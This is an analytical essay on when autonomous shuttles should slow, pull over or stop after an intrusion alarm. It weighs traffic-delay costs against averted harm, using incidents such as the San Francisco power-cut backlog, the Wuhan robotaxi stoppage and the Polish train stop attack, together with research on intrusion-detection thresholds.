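Most of these costs grow with the time the machine stays in the way, and traffic delay grows faster than the time itself. Suppose vehicles arrive at a rate *q*, can pass the stopped shuttle at a lower rate *c*, and can leave at a rate *s* once the road is clear. If the shuttle stays for a time *T*, the total delay to other vehicles is

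½ × (*q* − *c*) × *T*² × (*s* − *c*) ÷ (*s* − *q*)

When a halt causes a queue, the total delay grows with the square of the halt's length, because a longer halt delays more vehicles and makes each of them wait longer. Suppose 2,000 vehicles an hour arrive on a road that can carry 3,000, or 1,500 with one lane blocked. A 15-minute halt then delays other drivers by a total of about 23 vehicle-hours, and a 30-minute halt by about 94. If only 1,000 vehicles an hour arrived, the blocked road could still carry them all and no queue would form.

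Simultaneous halts last longer because the stopped shuttles have to share recovery crews. Suppose the shuttle operator has five crews and each takes 20 minutes to clear a shuttle. A shuttle that stops alone is cleared after 20 minutes. If 50 stop at once, the average shuttle stays for 110 minutes and the last ones stay for 200. If each blocks a similar but separate road, the 50 halts cause about 1,900 times as much traffic delay as one halt. Some drivers would take other routes, which would lower this figure, but queues from neighbouring streets could merge and raise it.

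The risk to emergency services rises in a similar way. If an ambulance or fire engine uses each street once every ten hours on average, a 20-minute halt has about a 3% chance of obstructing one. The 50 halts would obstruct about nine.

Before the service opens, an operator can estimate the harm an unnecessary halt would do on each street and convert the estimates to a common unit for calculating a trigger threshold. But a storm or power cut that stops many vehicles may also send out more ambulances and leave fewer police officers to direct traffic, in which case an estimate based on an ordinary day will be too low.

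### The backlog in San Francisco

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Waymo had hundreds of driverless taxis in the city. Fortune reported that some stopped at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle of junctions and forced drivers to swerve around them. One resident found five at the junction outside his home.

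Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes ask for confirmation before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, so many requests for confirmation arrived close together that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in streets that were already congested.

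A remote team with enough staff for an ordinary day can still fall behind when many requests arrive at once. Suppose 20 people each answer a request in 30 seconds, so the team handles 40 a minute. If requests from 200 cars are spread over an hour, hardly any of the cars wait, but if they all arrive in the same minute, the last car waits about five minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction.

Waymo paused its service on Saturday evening, after city officials urged people to stay off the streets, and resumed it on Sunday afternoon. It told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to depots in waves. According to the company, most passengers already on board completed their trips.

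Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure", because the company could not help so many cars at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when thousands of stopped robotaxis could block roads that rescuers needed.

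Waymo did not publish how many cars got stuck or for how long, so the failure rate across the 7,000 crossings is unknown. Its account still shows how a precaution can become a hazard as a fleet grows. Waymo introduced the confirmation requests early on as a precaution, and they worked in smaller outages. After this outage, it began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

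Intrusion alarms could create the same backlog if a specialist has to clear every halted shuttle. The fleet's usual 3.6 false alarms a day would be manageable, but a faulty software update could set off 200 within minutes. Because that cluster would look like an attack on the whole fleet, the operator would be more inclined to halt every shuttle just when halts would be most disruptive.

### The mass stoppage in Wuhan

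On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the internet company Baidu, stopped with passengers inside on fast roads in the Chinese city of Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that the cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer quoted in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) put the number of cars at 100 or more.

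During the Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan, some passengers opened the doors and left. Others were afraid to get out because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides (Associated Press, 2026). Police said nobody was injured. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions online videos in which other vehicles had rear-ended some of the cars.

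Wang also interviewed a passenger whose 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. His car stopped abruptly on the ring road, and customer service did not answer his calls. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". The car moved off the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded. Baidu offered him two free rides and two vouchers worth 20 yuan each (about $3), which he considered too little for the lost time and distress.

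The cause is still not public. Police attributed the stoppage to a system failure without saying what had failed. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with the company's central computers than had a fault in their driving software. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suggested that either communication trouble or a flaw in the algorithms could have triggered a "safe stop" whose designers had not allowed for a fleet-wide failure. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reported in July that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the details, and FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) reported that Baidu still had not done so by early September.

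A lost connection would fit the message about the network and the large number of cars that stopped on the same evening, but this remains a hypothesis. If it is correct, an attacker who could cut the link could stop the fleet without breaking into any of the cars.

### What followed the Wuhan stoppage

Baidu stopped taking passengers anywhere in Wuhan the next day. In April, three national agencies met officials from cities with driverless vehicles and asked them to review the vehicles' safety. China also stopped issuing new permits, according to anonymous sources in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Companies could not add robotaxis, begin new tests or move into new cities. Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide said their existing services were running normally, but the freeze restricted their growth too. On the day of the report, Baidu's shares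 fell by as much as 3.9% and the two rivals' shares fell by around 2%.

The industry review ended in late June, and some cities gradually began issuing permits again in July. Residents of a few outlying Wuhan districts could order rides from August. The full service had not returned by late November, when 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) reported that Baidu was testing cars in one district to prepare for a phased restart of commercial trials.

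People who had relied on the service lost a cheap way to travel. 王 (2026), in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*, puts the price of a 10-kilometre ride at 4 to 16 yuan, compared with 18 to 30 yuan in an ordinary taxi. Some drivers, however, thought traffic flowed better without the robotaxis.

A long suspension can cause a far greater loss of service than the halt that led to it. If 100 shuttles stopped for two hours, the fleet would lose 200 vehicle-hours of service. If the authorities then closed the whole fleet for four months, it would lose about 720,000. Even a 1% chance of such a closure would add an expected loss of 7,200 vehicle-hours, 36 times the direct loss. An operator cannot tell from one event in Wuhan whether the true chance is 1% or 50%, but an estimate of the expected loss that leaves out the risk of closure will be much too low.

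According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide to the country's regulations, China issued its first mandatory national standard for highly automated vehicles on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The draft completed in June allowed remote assistance but did not let a vehicle depend on it for driving, according to 王. If the connection becomes unstable or the remote team cannot help, the vehicle has to slow down, pull over or otherwise reach a safe stop by itself.

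Shanghai's new rules for test and demonstration vehicles require the company to send staff to an immobilised driverless vehicle within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). The company also needs one remote safety officer per vehicle, or one for every three with official approval. At one officer for every three vehicles, the 500 shuttles would need 167 officers on duty. That would be a large permanent expense, but they could deal with a sudden rush of requests much faster than 20 people could.

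### Other places where stopping caused harm

San Francisco and Wuhan were unusually large events. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, collected smaller ones from news reports, hearings and court documents. Their survey of June 2026 shows how much the location of a stop matters:

- In 2023, San Francisco's transport agency reported repeated unplanned stops that blocked buses, light rail and streetcars. A car can often steer around a stopped vehicle, but a streetcar cannot leave its rails.
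- In the same year, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in North Beach, a San Francisco neighbourhood with narrow streets. They clustered together in the traffic lanes and could not move.
- During severe weather in Austin, Texas, in 2024, several cars pulled over as a precaution. Some of them partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp, and hid the road ahead from other drivers.
- In Austin in 2026, a car stopped in the road near a shooting that left three people dead and 14 in hospital. It blocked an ambulance crew until emergency workers steered it out of the way.

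The Austin storm showed that a roadside stop is not always harmless. The cars behaved as their designers intended, but they chose poor places to stop.

The survey also includes an October 2023 accident in San Francisco, in which a robotaxi operated by Cruise ran over a pedestrian whom a human driver had just hit. Tandon and colleagues attribute the additional harm to a sudden stop in their text, but their table of incidents records that the car dragged the pedestrian. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) order suspending Cruise's permits that month supports the table. The car stopped after the impact, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, moving about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 miles per hour.

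In that case, the car would have done less harm by staying where it was. It moved to reach a better stopping place, which is normally the less harmful choice, but it had not detected that someone was under it. A fallback therefore needs a rule for the moments after a collision, when any further movement may injure someone.

The survey cannot show how often halts cause harm, because it does not count the stops that caused no trouble, and a car that obstructs an ambulance is more likely to reach the news than one waiting at the kerb. Several of its entries are not halts. In one, driverless cars drove through emergency scenes and into fallen wires, and in another, a car drove away from police officers who had stopped it.

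### The cost of failing to stop

Driving on can be a worse mistake than stopping, and regulators act against it too. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on U.S. Route 101 on 5 November 2026. In another recent incident, a Waymo car appeared to try to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. California's DMV barred the company's driverless cars from all the state's freeways from 11 November.

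KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the DMV's reason for banning Waymo from freeways, an "imminent hazard to public safety" from cars that kept entering areas where people were working. Similar incidents had occurred on 18 May, and earlier restrictions and corrections had not prevented new ones. The ban stays in force until Waymo demonstrates that it has fixed the problem. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that there were no injuries or collisions near the Route 101 site. Waymo also restricted its own freeway driving in other states while it reviewed its cars' performance.

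The DMV did not mention any intrusion, and neither the incidents nor the halts test intrusion detectors. But the incidents show that an operator cannot escape losses by making its vehicles less likely to stop. Cars that kept moving led to a suspension in California, just as cars that stayed still did in Wuhan. After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo made changes meant to reduce hesitation at dark junctions. The DMV's reasons do not connect those changes with the freeway incidents, but any change that makes a vehicle hesitate less needs a separate check that the vehicle still stops when it should.

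### When an attacker wants the halt

So far the halts have been accidents. If stopping a fleet blocks a city, an attacker may choose to cause that stop instead of a crash, because it can be much easier. The attacker does not have to control the steering or know where the vehicle is going, since the vehicle's own safety system stops it.

In an attack in August 2023, unauthorized people halted more than 20 trains in north-west Poland by broadcasting a radio signal that brings nearby trains to an emergency stop. Railway staff use the signal when they notice a danger, such as an obstacle on the line. The trains' equipment could not check who was sending it. Nobody was hurt, and services resumed within hours.

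The disruption to trains was milder than a similar attack on road vehicles might be. Railway signals keep following trains a safe distance away, so a train that stops suddenly is unlikely to be hit from behind. When a shuttle stops suddenly on a road, avoiding a collision depends on the driver behind noticing in time, and the shuttle's passengers may try to walk through moving traffic.

Even a correct alarm can lead to an unnecessary halt, so a better intrusion detector does not solve the problem. Suppose an attacker sends forged messages to a shuttle just to set off its alarm. The alarm is correct because the messages are an intrusion, but halting gives the attacker what they wanted. The operator therefore needs to know both whether there is an intruder and what an intruder could do if the shuttle kept moving. If the forged messages can reach only the alarm, it may be safer to drive on.

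### Defences against triggered halts

The most direct defence against a forged stop command is authentication. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a code from the message, and the vehicle obeys only if the code is correct. The message also includes the time or a sequence number, so an attacker cannot record a genuine command and send it again. This would have blocked the kind of forgery used in Poland.

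Requiring a key for stop commands means that not everyone nearby can stop the machine in an emergency. A worker whose key has expired, or a police officer who never had one, might be unable to stop a shuttle heading for a hole in the road. Tandon and colleagues want driverless cars to respond to gestures and spoken instructions from people in authority, which could help to clear a blocked street. But a gesture can't be authenticated with a secret key, so an impostor could use the same one. One compromise is to let unauthenticated signals slow the shuttle but require a key to halt it. Authentication also doesn't stop an attacker from setting off the intrusion detector, because that doesn't involve a stop command.

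With local corroboration, the shuttle halts only when separate evidence on board supports the alarm, such as an alarm from a second detector that uses different sensors. Suppose a shuttle has two detectors, each as accurate as the fleet's present one, and their errors are independent. Requiring both to agree reduces the chance of a false alarm at each check from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 billion, but it raises the share of missed intrusions from 10% to 19%.

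Real errors are rarely independent. A hailstorm could disturb both detectors, and an attacker who knows the rule could try to set off both. The shuttle also has to wait for the slower detector, which may take too long when the safe window is less than a second. Local evidence also doesn't reveal some dangers. A train driver cannot see an obstacle around the next bend, and a shuttle may not detect a malicious software update that specialists have already discovered elsewhere.

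Limiting how often the same kind of alarm can halt a machine prevents an attacker from stopping it repeatedly. Once a specialist has checked a shuttle and found nothing, further alarms of that kind could cap its speed for the rest of the day instead of halting it. The operator could also require a person's approval before alarms halt more than five shuttles at a time. Without such limits, repeated attacks could keep the shuttles safe but useless, like Abdi and colleagues' laboratory helicopter.

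An attacker can use up a limit on halts. Someone could set off a harmless alarm in the morning, wait for the specialist to clear the shuttle, and begin the real intrusion in the afternoon, when another alarm would only cap the shuttle's speed. The limit should therefore apply only to halts triggered by an intrusion alarm alone. It should never prevent the safety controller from acting when the shuttle's position and speed show that a collision is close.

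Staggering the stops reduces the harm when the operator decides to halt many vehicles. With five crews that each need 20 minutes per shuttle, the operator could stop five shuttles every 20 minutes instead of all 50 at once. Each shuttle would then block its street for only 20 minutes, and the total blocked time would fall from 5,500 shuttle-minutes to 1,000. Waymo returned its parked cars in waves for similar reasons, although the cars in San Francisco were already out of traffic.

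Staggering the halt gives a real attacker more time. The last five shuttles would keep driving for three hours after the first five had stopped, and an intruder might control one of them throughout. The operator could shorten the wait by having the shuttles that can park themselves off the road do so immediately, and saving the crews for those that cannot. Staggering is reasonable when the evidence of an intrusion is weak, or when a speed cap that the intruder cannot lift keeps the remaining shuttles from doing much damage. If the operator knows that someone is steering shuttles into people, stopping every shuttle at once does less harm, even though it blocks streets.

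## Deciding how much evidence should trigger a fallback

A fallback action is worth taking when the harm it is likely to prevent is greater than the harm it causes. An operator can use this principle to calculate a trigger threshold for each action, which is how probable an intrusion must be before the action is worth taking. Disruptive actions need much stronger evidence than gentle ones, for which a weak alarm may be enough.

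### The expected-cost rule

The calculation uses four quantities:

- *p* is the belief, the probability that an intrusion is under way.
- *L* is the harm the intrusion would cause if nobody responded.
- *e* is the share of that harm that the action averts.
- *H* is the cost of the action itself, which has to be paid whether or not the alarm is true.

If the operator does nothing, the expected harm is *pL*. If the operator acts, it is *H* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*, which is the cost of the action plus the harm it fails to avert. Acting is better when

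*p* × *e* × *L* > *H*, or *p* > *H* ÷ (*eL*)

*Predictability and economic value* traces the simplest version of this rule to weather forecasting in the early twentieth century. Someone who can protect a road against ice at cost *C*, and would otherwise lose *L* if ice formed, should act when the probability of ice exceeds *C* ÷ *L*. This version assumes the action prevents the whole loss, so *e* is 1.

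On a compromised machine, *e* can be much lower. If the alarm comes too late for a safe stop, or the attacker controls the brakes, stopping may prevent almost no harm. The threshold then rises steeply, and if *e* is zero, no amount of evidence makes the action worthwhile.

### Thresholds for the shuttles

Suppose an intrusion on a shuttle causes an average of 1,000 units of harm if nobody responds. The table gives illustrative values for three fallback actions. The figures for the harm caused by each action are for one shuttle acting alone, since each halt does more harm when many happen at once.

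| Action | Cost *H* | Share of harm averted *e* | Trigger threshold *H* ÷ (*eL*) | Alarms it can afford per real intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Pull over | 5 | 0.6 | 0.83% | 120 |
| Stop in lane | 20 | 0.8 | 2.5% | 40 |

After one alarm, the estimated probability of an intrusion is only about 0.15% because real intrusions are so rare. Slowing is still worthwhile because it averts an expected 0.45 units of harm, which exceeds its penalty of 0.3. Pulling over would avert 0.9 units with a penalty of 5, and stopping in the lane would avert 1.2 units with a penalty of 20, so one alarm doesn't justify either.

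An action that passes its threshold is better than driving on, but a milder action may be better still. At a belief of 1%, pulling over averts 6 units for a cost of 5, a gain of 1 unit, while slowing averts 3 units for a cost of 0.3, a gain of 2.7. Pulling over becomes the better choice only when the extra harm it averts covers its extra cost:

(5 − 0.3) ÷ [(0.6 − 0.3) × 1,000] = 1.57%

By the same calculation, stopping in the lane becomes better than pulling over at a belief of 7.5%.

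These results depend on rough estimates. Lee, Fan and colleagues warn in *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* that expressing every cost in a common unit usually gives misleading results, and they recommend comparing relative sizes instead. The shuttle thresholds depend only on the ratio of *H* to *L*, so the choice of unit doesn't affect them, but an error in the ratio does. If slowing cost 0.5 units instead of 0.3, its threshold would rise to 0.17% and one alarm would no longer justify it. The case against pulling over is less sensitive to such errors, because one alarm would justify pulling over only if its cost were less than a fifth of the estimate.

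The threshold also changes along the route. Pulling over next to an empty lay-by might carry a loss of 1 unit, which would lower its threshold to 0.17%. On a fast road without a shoulder, the loss might be 20 units, which would raise the threshold to 3.3%.

### Checking the rule over a year

Each year, the fleet has about 2.2 intrusions and the detector raises about 1,316 alarms, two of which are correct. The table shows what would happen if every shuttle responded to every alarm in the same way.

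| Response to every alarm | Cost of the actions | Harm averted | Total cost, including remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0 | 0 | 2,190 |
| Slow down | 395 | 591 | 1,994 |
| Pull over | 6,580 | 1,183 | 7,587 |
| Stop in lane | 26,319 | 1,577 | 26,933 |

Slowing down causes about 394 units of harm on false alarms and less than 1 on real ones, and it prevents 591. Pulling over causes about 6,600 units, three times the harm that all the intrusions would do if nobody responded.

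Even slowing reduces the total by only 9%, partly because it averts less than a third of the harm and partly because the detector misses some intrusions. A better detector would help more than a more drastic response. If false alarms were ten times rarer, the estimated probability of an intrusion after one alarm would rise to about 1.5%, and slowing would save about 550 units a year instead of 196. Pulling over would then be better than driving on, but still slightly worse than slowing.

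Earthquake warnings pose a similar problem, because stopping a train costs the same whether or not the ground then shakes. Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, show that some alerts will be false and others missed even when the system knows an earthquake's size and location accurately, since the strength of shaking varies so much. *Real-Time Seismic Intensity Measurements Prediction for Earthquake Early Warning* gives their formula for the share of losses that a warning system saves:

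[1 − (*f* + 1) ÷ *r*] ÷ (*m* + 1)

Here *f* is the number of false alerts per correct alert, *m* is the number of missed events per correct alert, and *r* is the user's tolerance of false alerts. For the shuttles, *f* is about 667 and *m* is 0.11. If *r* comes from the last column of the table of thresholds, the net benefit of slowing is about 30% of what it would be if the detector were perfect and slowing did no harm itself. The result for pulling over is negative, which means it does more harm than it prevents.

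### Setting the detector and the response together

An operator can usually adjust the detector as well as the response. In *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ulvila and Gaffney (2003) used a decision tree to find the best combination of detector setting and response for a computer network. The tree lists each possible report, response and outcome with its probability and cost. In their main example, failing to respond to an intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm.

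In that analysis, the best response depends on what share of network sessions are intrusions. If the share is below about one in 15 million, the administrator should ignore every alarm. If it is above 0.71%, the administrator should treat every session as an intrusion, with or without an alarm. Between these limits, the administrator should respond to alarms. On a vehicle, a permanent speed cap is the equivalent of treating every session as an intrusion.

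The best detector setting also changes with the base rate. Near the lower limit, the best setting catches 60% of intrusions, with a 2 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm per session. In a large 1998 test that simulated an air force base's network, 43 of 660,000 sessions were intrusions. At that rate, the best setting was more sensitive and caught 72% of intrusions, with a 15 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm per session.

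Ulvila and Gaffney's main analysis assumes that responding to a real intrusion causes no loss and prevents all the harm, so their rule is to respond once the believed probability of an intrusion exceeds 1 in 501, or about 0.2%. A shuttle that pulls over incurs the loss from stopping even when the alarm is true, and still suffers 40% of the harm. Applying their simpler formula to pulling over would set the threshold at about 0.5% instead of 0.83%, and the shuttles would pull over too readily.

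The right sensitivity also depends on how much damage an unnecessary response does. In *Performance and Resilience of Cyber-Physical Control Systems with Reactive Attack Mitigation* (2019), Lakshminarayana, Karachiwala and colleagues studied this in a simulated control system whose sensor readings an attacker could falsify. After an alarm, the system estimated how much of the reading was false and subtracted that amount. They varied the accuracy of this correction and measured the resulting error in the system's estimate of its own state.

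Lakshminarayana and colleagues measured the harm from false alarms by running the system without any attack and comparing it with one that had a perfect detector. They measured the harm from missed attacks by making the same comparison under the most damaging attack they could calculate. Raising the detector's threshold reduced the harm from false alarms and increased the harm from missed attacks. But when the correction was accurate, false alarms did little harm even at a low threshold, and when it was perfect, they did none. When the correction was poor, responding all the time without an attack did more harm than missing attacks did at a moderate threshold. The researchers therefore recommend a low threshold for a system with an accurate correction and a high one for a system with a crude correction.

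This supports giving the shuttles at least one action with a low *H*, which they could take on weaker evidence. However, the study's two costs are not directly comparable in practice, because one comes from a system that is never attacked and the other from a system under constant attack. An operator who expects two intrusions a year would have to weight the cost of false alarms much more heavily, and would choose a higher threshold than a direct comparison suggests.

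### When the base rate is unknown

The yearly sum assumes one intrusion per million hours, but the operator of a new fleet may not be able to rule out a rate 100 times higher or lower. Across that range, the estimated probability of an intrusion after one alarm runs from almost zero to 13%. Even slowing down is not worthwhile at the lowest rate, but stopping in the lane is the best response at the highest.

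*A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon, 2006) proposes choosing the detector setting with the lowest expected loss against the worst attacker in a plausible range. In most practical cases, the worst attacker is the one who attacks most often.

For the shuttles' responses, this approach considers only the 13% belief. The expected harm after an alarm is then 130 units for driving on, 91 for slowing, 57 for pulling over and 46 for stopping in the lane, so the shuttles would stop in the lane at every alarm. If intrusions occurred once per million hours, that policy would cause about 12 times as much expected harm as ignoring the detector.

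A less extreme method uses regret, the difference between the result of the chosen action and the result of the best action under the true belief. The operator finds the largest regret each action could cause and chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest.

| Response to one alarm | Regret if the belief is near 0 | Regret if the belief is 13% | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0 | 84 | 84 |
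| Slow down | 0.3 | 45 | 45 |
| Pull over | 5 | 11 | 11 |
| Stop in lane | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Pulling over has the smallest worst-case regret, although it was much worse than slowing in the yearly sum. The results differ because the yearly sum leaves out the high base rate, while worst-case regret gives it full weight however unlikely it is.

The yearly sum is appropriate when the operator has good reason to trust the estimated base rate and will face the same decision many times. Worst-case regret is more useful in the first days of a service, or just after the threat suddenly changes, when the operator has no basis for saying which part of the range is more likely. Its result depends heavily on the upper end of the range. If the highest plausible belief were below about 3.2%, slowing would have a smaller worst-case regret than pulling over.

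An operator can soon reduce this uncertainty by investigating alarms. Suppose the shuttles pull over at every alarm in the first week and specialists investigate each one. If intrusions are rare, there will be about 25 false alarms, at a total cost of about 126 units. At the highest base rate, the detector would catch about four real intrusions a week, and would catch none in only about 2% of weeks. So if the investigations reliably reveal real intrusions and find none, the highest rate is very unlikely, and the shuttles can begin slowing at alarms instead of pulling over.

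If the operator can give even a rough probability to the high rate, the expected-cost rule works again. For example, if there is a 5% chance that the belief should be 13% and a 95% chance that it should be 0.15%, the weighted average is 0.79%, and slowing is best. If the chance of the higher belief is 20%, the average is 2.7%, and pulling over is best.

### Attackers who know the threshold

So far the calculation has treated intrusions as if they happened at random, but attackers can choose when to strike and may know how the system responds. Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, treat the choice of a detector's threshold as a game. The defender sets the threshold first. The attacker then works out how long detection will take and starts at the moment that will cause the most damage. The defender's loss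 is

*C* × *F* × *T* + the damage from the start of the attack until detection

where *C* is the cost of investigating a false alarm, *F* is the false-alarm rate and *T* is the number of time steps. A higher threshold reduces the first part and increases the second.

Their example is a city water network over 24 hours, in which an attack does more damage when people are using more water. If a false alarm adds 8 units to the defender's loss, the best fixed threshold takes six hours to detect an attack. The attacker starts in the ninth hour and causes 99 units of damage before being detected, and the defender's total loss is 181.86 units.

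The researchers then allowed the threshold to change during the day, at a cost of 10 units per change. Under the best plan, the detector was very insensitive until the eleventh hour, taking 23 hours to detect an attack. The threshold was then lowered so that detection took one hour around peak demand, and later in the day it took three hours. The attacker's best option was to start in the thirteenth hour, causing 39 units of damage. The defender's total loss fell by 24% to 138.88, even though the combined cost of false alarms and threshold changes rose from about 83 to 100 units.

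A shuttle can vary its trigger threshold in the same way, for example by responding to weaker evidence near a school at closing time. But if the threshold depends only on the harm the response would do, an attacker can exploit it. A shuttle that needs stronger evidence to pull over on fast roads is a better target there, and a crash at high speed also does more harm. The operator should therefore estimate *L* for an attacker who picks the worst moment on each road. If that raised *L* on a fast road from 1,000 to 4,000 units, the threshold for pulling over would fall from 3.3% to 0.83%, the same as on an ordinary street.

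The water-network calculation assumes that one attack is certain to happen during the day. The shuttle fleet has an intrusion only about once every 167 days, so a daily calculation should count only 1/167 of the attack's damage, which would favour a much higher threshold. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) points out another assumption, that the detector can detect the attack at all. It describes later work that extends the fixed threshold to stealthy sensor attacks and proves that a best threshold still exists.

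Attackers also have to decide how strongly to attack. In a numerical example from Lakshminarayana and colleagues, a weak attack did little damage and a strong one usually triggered the correction. The most damaging attack had intermediate strength, and the detector caught it only 30% of the time at each step. In their power-grid simulation, an attack planned this way pulled a voltage from its target of 0.835 down to about 0.65 in 30 steps, even though the system corrected the false readings perfectly whenever an alarm sounded. An operator who estimates *e* by staging obvious attacks will therefore overestimate how much harm a fallback averts.

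*Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019) describes a benefit of sensitive detectors that the yearly sum leaves out. A low threshold forces attackers who want to stay hidden to weaken their attacks, so it can reduce harm even when no alarm sounds. According to the survey, predictable rules are also risky. If a company investigates only alarms on its most valuable systems, an attacker can target the others without being investigated. The shuttle operator could counter this by having specialists inspect a few randomly chosen shuttles whose readings stayed just below the threshold.

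Cárdenas and colleagues note that an intruder can deliberately trigger false alarms by sending messages that look harmless to whoever investigates. After a run of such alarms, the operator may raise the threshold to save money, which makes a real intrusion easier. It is safer to find out why false alarms have increased before changing the threshold.

### Aircraft and lifts

Hobbs and colleagues compare two machines that need opposite settings. A lift door should almost never fail to detect a person in its way, but it can reopen without need fairly often because people can usually take the stairs. The system that automatically pulls an F-16 away from the ground must very rarely do so unnecessarily, because that interrupts the mission. In the expected-cost rule, *H* is tiny for the lift door and large for the aircraft.

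The aircraft's designers required its collision-avoidance system first to do no harm, then to avoid interfering with the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. To find out what pilots would regard as interference, researchers in 1995 had them fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers then decided that the system should take over only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid a crash, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted.

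Waiting until the last moment reduces an aircraft's false alarms because the evidence of a crash becomes clearer as the ground gets closer. A shuttle can also wait when its safety controller is tracking the distance to an obstacle, but an intrusion alarm doesn't show how much time is left. If an attacker can make the shuttle unrecoverable in 0.71 seconds, there is little time to gather more evidence, so the first response must cause little enough harm or disruption to be worth using while the estimated probability of an intrusion is still low. Slowing briefly on a quiet street is such a response, like reopening a lift door, but stopping in fast traffic is closer to the aircraft's emergency manoeuvre.

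### Whether a large enough harm justifies always stopping

Because a hijacked shuttle could kill people, it may seem wrong to drive on after any alarm just to avoid the cost of stopping. The mathematics supports this objection if *L* is large enough, because every threshold then falls below 0.15%. Lee and colleagues come close to this view for computer networks. They compare the cost of a response with the greatest damage the suspected attack could do, without discounting that damage for doubt about the alarm. On the shuttles' scale, the greatest possible damage always exceeds the cost of a stop, so this comparison would favour stopping at every alarm.

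Stopping in the lane would be the best response to one alarm only if *L* were at least 50,000 units, or 50 times the illustrative estimate. Some intrusions might be that harmful, but *L* is an average over all intrusions. If one intrusion in 100 caused 50,000 units of harm and the others caused about 500 each, the average would still be only about 1,000. An operator who used 50,000 would also have to use the probability of that kind of intrusion, which would be about 0.0015% after one alarm.

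The threshold for triggering a fallback should account for rare disasters caused by stopping as well as those caused by an intrusion. A sudden stop can kill people, for instance by causing a high-speed collision or blocking an ambulance. An operator who considers the worst possible intrusion but only the usual effects of a stop will stop the system too often.

If the average harm were 50,000 units, stopping at every alarm would not be enough. Missed intrusions would still cause about 11,000 units of harm a year, and detected ones would cause another 20,000 despite the stops. In that case, the operator should first consider permanent speed limits, stronger isolation of the brakes, or keeping the shuttles off the road until they are harder to attack.

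A system that ignores the downsides of intervening can intervene too much, as happened in a driving simulation. In *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, a car's software combines several warning signs into a risk score. When the score exceeds 0.3, the software mixes a protective action, such as a speed cap, into its normal driving. It learns from experience which action to choose, and it normally receives a small penalty for changing the car's course or speed. Without this penalty, it intervened too much. The share of trips completed without a collision or leaving the road fell from 85% to 74%, and the average speed dropped from 22.8 to 16.6 km/h, while safety violations per trip hardly changed, from 0.75 to 0.72. The result supports including *H* in the decision, although the 0.3 threshold can't be compared with the shuttles' thresholds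 because the risk score is not a probability of intrusion.

### Whether frequent alarms teach people to ignore them

If people have to deal with every alarm, a threshold of 0.1% is a bad idea. More than 99.8% of the shuttle alarms are false, and staff who see 1,300 of them a year will stop taking them seriously. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, include this problem in a model of weather warnings through a compliance rate *q*, the share of warnings that people act on. In the shuttles' terms, the expected gain from an alarm becomes

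*q* × (*peL* − *H*)

If *q* stays the same, it reduces the harms and benefits by the same proportion, so the threshold does not change. But if false alarms make *q* fall, each one also reduces the value of later warnings, so warning less often can be better.

The loss could easily outweigh the benefit of slowing. Suppose a stronger alarm raises the belief to 20%, so that stopping in the lane has an expected gain of 140 units. If tired staff ignored two such alarms in a year, the loss would be 280 units, more than the 196 that slowing saves in a year.

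The solution is to keep the weakest alarms away from people. A shuttle can slow down by itself, record the event for a weekly review, and alert the control room only if the evidence grows stronger. People would usually be too slow to help at this stage. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) criticises vehicle intrusion detectors that only alert a person, because a false radio message from another vehicle can reach the driving software within about 100 milliseconds, before anyone could read the alert.

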